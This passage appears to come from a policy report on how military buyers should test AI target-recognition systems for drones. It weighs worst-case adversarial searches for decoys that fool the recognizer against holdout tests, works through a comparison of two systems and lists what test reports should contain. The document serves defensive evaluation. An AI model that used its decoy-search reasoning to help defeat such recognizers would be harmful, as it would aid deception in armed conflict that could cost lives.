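A buyer should limit how often a supplier can resubmit. Suppose retraining never fixes a serious weakness, and each independent search has a 20% chance of missing it. A supplier allowed five attempts then has a 67% chance of passing at least once. The acceptance decision should therefore account for every round, including the failed ones.

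US guidance supports repeated testing. The February 2025 guidebook advises that repeat tests of systems that keep learning cover worst-case as well as average performance. Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to state when and how often models are retrained and which tests follow. The Department of Defense also requires evaluators to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for different hardware. Evaluators may therefore need to repeat a laboratory search of the full model on the smaller version that runs on the drone.

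Testing can also continue after acceptance. The September 2025 guidebook recommends that red teams keep trying to make fielded systems fail, partly because many failures with serious consequences are very rare. If the supplier retrains the recognizer on newly found failures, testers should run another search.

### Arguments for searching

Opponents choose what the recognizer sees, and a holdout test doesn't measure how well they could choose objects that fool it. At the start of a war, an opponent without the model has to guess which objects will work. But the opponent can learn from each missile that hits a decoy, and so run a slow black-box search on the battlefield. The argument for a worst-case search is therefore stronger if the buyer expects a long conflict or sells the same system to many countries.

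An average can also hide a rare but severe error. Suppose a holdout set has equal numbers of views of 300 types of unknown object, and the recognizer accepts one type of ambulance as known in 90% of its views. That ambulance adds only 0.3 percentage points to the average acceptance rate. A human reviewer might catch the mistake before anyone fires, but may have little time. Kane and Chaudhry report that US forces used AI to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

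A buyer worried about ambulances could photograph many kinds of ambulance and report the recognizer's results on them separately. This is cheaper than a search and gives a more useful rate, so the buyer should do it first. But it works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A recognizer's mistakes can be far from anything on a tester's list of lookalikes, as when one model identified photographs of beads as a leopard.

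### Arguments against, and how a buyer can respond

Every model fails some worst-case search, so how much a buyer learns from a failure depends on what the search could use. The buyer learns almost nothing if it could use arbitrary pixels, but much more if it was limited to real vehicles, ordinary weather and a fixed number of queries. Even if two recognizers fail, one may accept an ambulance from a single narrow angle and the other from half of all directions. The buyer can also use the failures to restrict how troops use the system, for example by requiring a second sensor in haze.

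The results also depend on the testers' skill and effort, just as holdout results depend on testers' choices. An inexperienced team can make a weak product look strong, and a supplier who pays for the test has a reason to hire one. The buyer can reduce this problem by choosing an independent team and giving it the same budget for every product. The team should also first try its method on a recognizer with known weaknesses.

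A harder problem is that worst-case search has no natural pass mark. If the holdout sample matches the operational distribution, a buyer can use the holdout rate to estimate how many missiles will be wasted per month, but a search success rate of 20% can't be converted into such an estimate.

Safe makers have a similar problem, because anyone with enough time and tools can open a safe. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, rates some safes by how many minutes they resist an attack with specified tools. A buyer of recognizers could likewise require that an agreed search, limited to 10,000 queries, find no object that the recognizer falsely accepts as a missile launcher. The query limit would be a convention, and the buyer would need experience with several products to choose it sensibly. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook recommends documenting risk tolerance and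 acceptable behavior before deployment. Doing so would also keep the buyer from adjusting the pass mark to suit a favored supplier.

Probably the most important objection for decoys is the earlier one from Gilmer and colleagues, that an opponent may have easier ways to cause the same harm. For example, knocking over a stop sign is easier than carefully designing a sticker that makes a self-driving car miss it. Similarly, an army that can buy inflatable tanks may have no use for an odd-looking object that fools only one recognizer. If the inflatable tanks fool every product on offer, choosing the one with a lower search success rate won't save many missiles.

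Testers should try cheap deceptions first, such as inflatable tanks. A more elaborate search is worthwhile against an opponent if it might find a deception that is cheaper than an inflatable tank, easier to move or harder to counter. Even when cheap decoys are available, the search is useful for finding accidental errors. A recognizer can mistake an undisguised ambulance for a missile launcher, and a search over real vehicles may find that error before the system is in use.

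### Choosing between two systems

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two recognizers that accept the same share of known vehicles. In a holdout test, system A falsely accepts 1% of unknown objects and system B accepts 2%. A worst-case search with equal effort on each system finds a valid false acceptance in 60% of attempts against A and 20% of attempts against B.

Let a be the share of unknown objects in use that an opponent controls. Assume that each of these objects succeeds as often as a search attempt, and that the rest behave like the holdout sample. The false acceptance rates are then

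A: 0.01 · (1 − a) + 0.60 · a

B: 0.02 · (1 − a) + 0.20 · a

They are equal when a = 0.01 / 0.41, or about 2.4%.

| Share the opponent controls | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 30.5% | 11.0% |

B is the better choice if more than about one unknown object in 41 comes from such an opponent. An army that expects many decoys could easily be above that level, while a coast guard that uses the recognizer to sort ordinary shipping might be well below it.

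The break-even share depends heavily on the opponent's ability. If only a quarter of the opponent's objects fool the recognizer as often as those found by the search, and the rest do so no more often than ordinary unknowns, the share rises to about 9.8%.

A very capable opponent can also reverse the result. Suppose the opponent has a copy of the recognizer, tests designs against it and builds only the ones it accepts. Nearly all of the opponent's objects will then succeed against either system, and A will have the lower overall rate because it handles ordinary unknowns better. B still takes more attempts to defeat, since the opponent needs five on average to find a design that works, compared with fewer than two for A. This matters little if an attempt is a few minutes of simulation, but it could matter a great deal if the opponent has to build each decoy and wait for someone to shoot at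 it.

The buyer should also consider how certain the four percentages are. If each holdout rate comes from 1,000 independent images, the counts are 10 and 20, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. The difference between 60 and 20 successes in 100 independent search attempts is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that B resists the search better is therefore stronger than the evidence that A is better on average.

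The severity of the failures could still outweigh these considerations. If A's failures are mostly scrap metal accepted as supply trucks, while 12 of B's 20 are ambulances accepted as missile launchers, many buyers would choose A. A buyer could also accept B on the condition that a second sensor confirms every launcher. The overall false acceptance rate would not show how severe the failures are, so the buyer needs to see them individually.

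### What the test report should state

A buyer can compare search results only if the test reports describe the searches in enough detail. The example column shows entries from an invented report.

| Item | What testers should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | The objects, conditions and changes that the search could use, and how testers checked validity | 60 unknown vehicle types, all bearings, ranges of 1 to 4 km, light haze; class taken from simulator records |
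| Access | What testers could see of the model, and which version they tested | Scores and labels but no weights; compressed version installed on the drone |
| Effort | Methods, queries, restarts, working time and stopping rule | Two search methods, 100 attempts of 2,000 renders each, six weeks |
| Valid failures | Attempts, confirmed failures, doubtful cases and distinct failures, with the threshold | 20 valid failures in 100 attempts, 4 doubtful; 9 distinct, of which 5 recurred with the real sensor |
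| Severity | What each object was, what the recognizer called it, and how wide a range of conditions caused the error | Ambulance accepted as a missile launcher across 18° of bearing |

Testers should report the threshold, the share of known vehicles that the recognizer accepts, and the highest score for each unknown object, including objects that the recognizer always rejected. If the threshold is 0.78, for example, an ambulance that reached 0.77 deserves more attention than a garden shed that never exceeded 0.20.

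The count of distinct failures matters because a search can find the same one many times. Twenty failures that all involve one ambulance at nearly the same angle may have a single cause, while failures on twenty different vehicles suggest a broader weakness. Testers should explain how they grouped the failures, since a rule that treats less similar failures as the same gives a smaller count.

The full list of failures would help an opponent design decoys, so the buyer will probably want to classify it. An unclassified summary could still give the feasible set, the search effort and the number of failures at each level of severity. This summary could go in the model card, a short document on a model's abilities and limits that Manual 5000.101 already requires test strategies to include.

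A report of no failures needs the same detail. Finding nothing in 200 queries is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in 200,000 with a method that had found most of the planted weaknesses in another recognizer.
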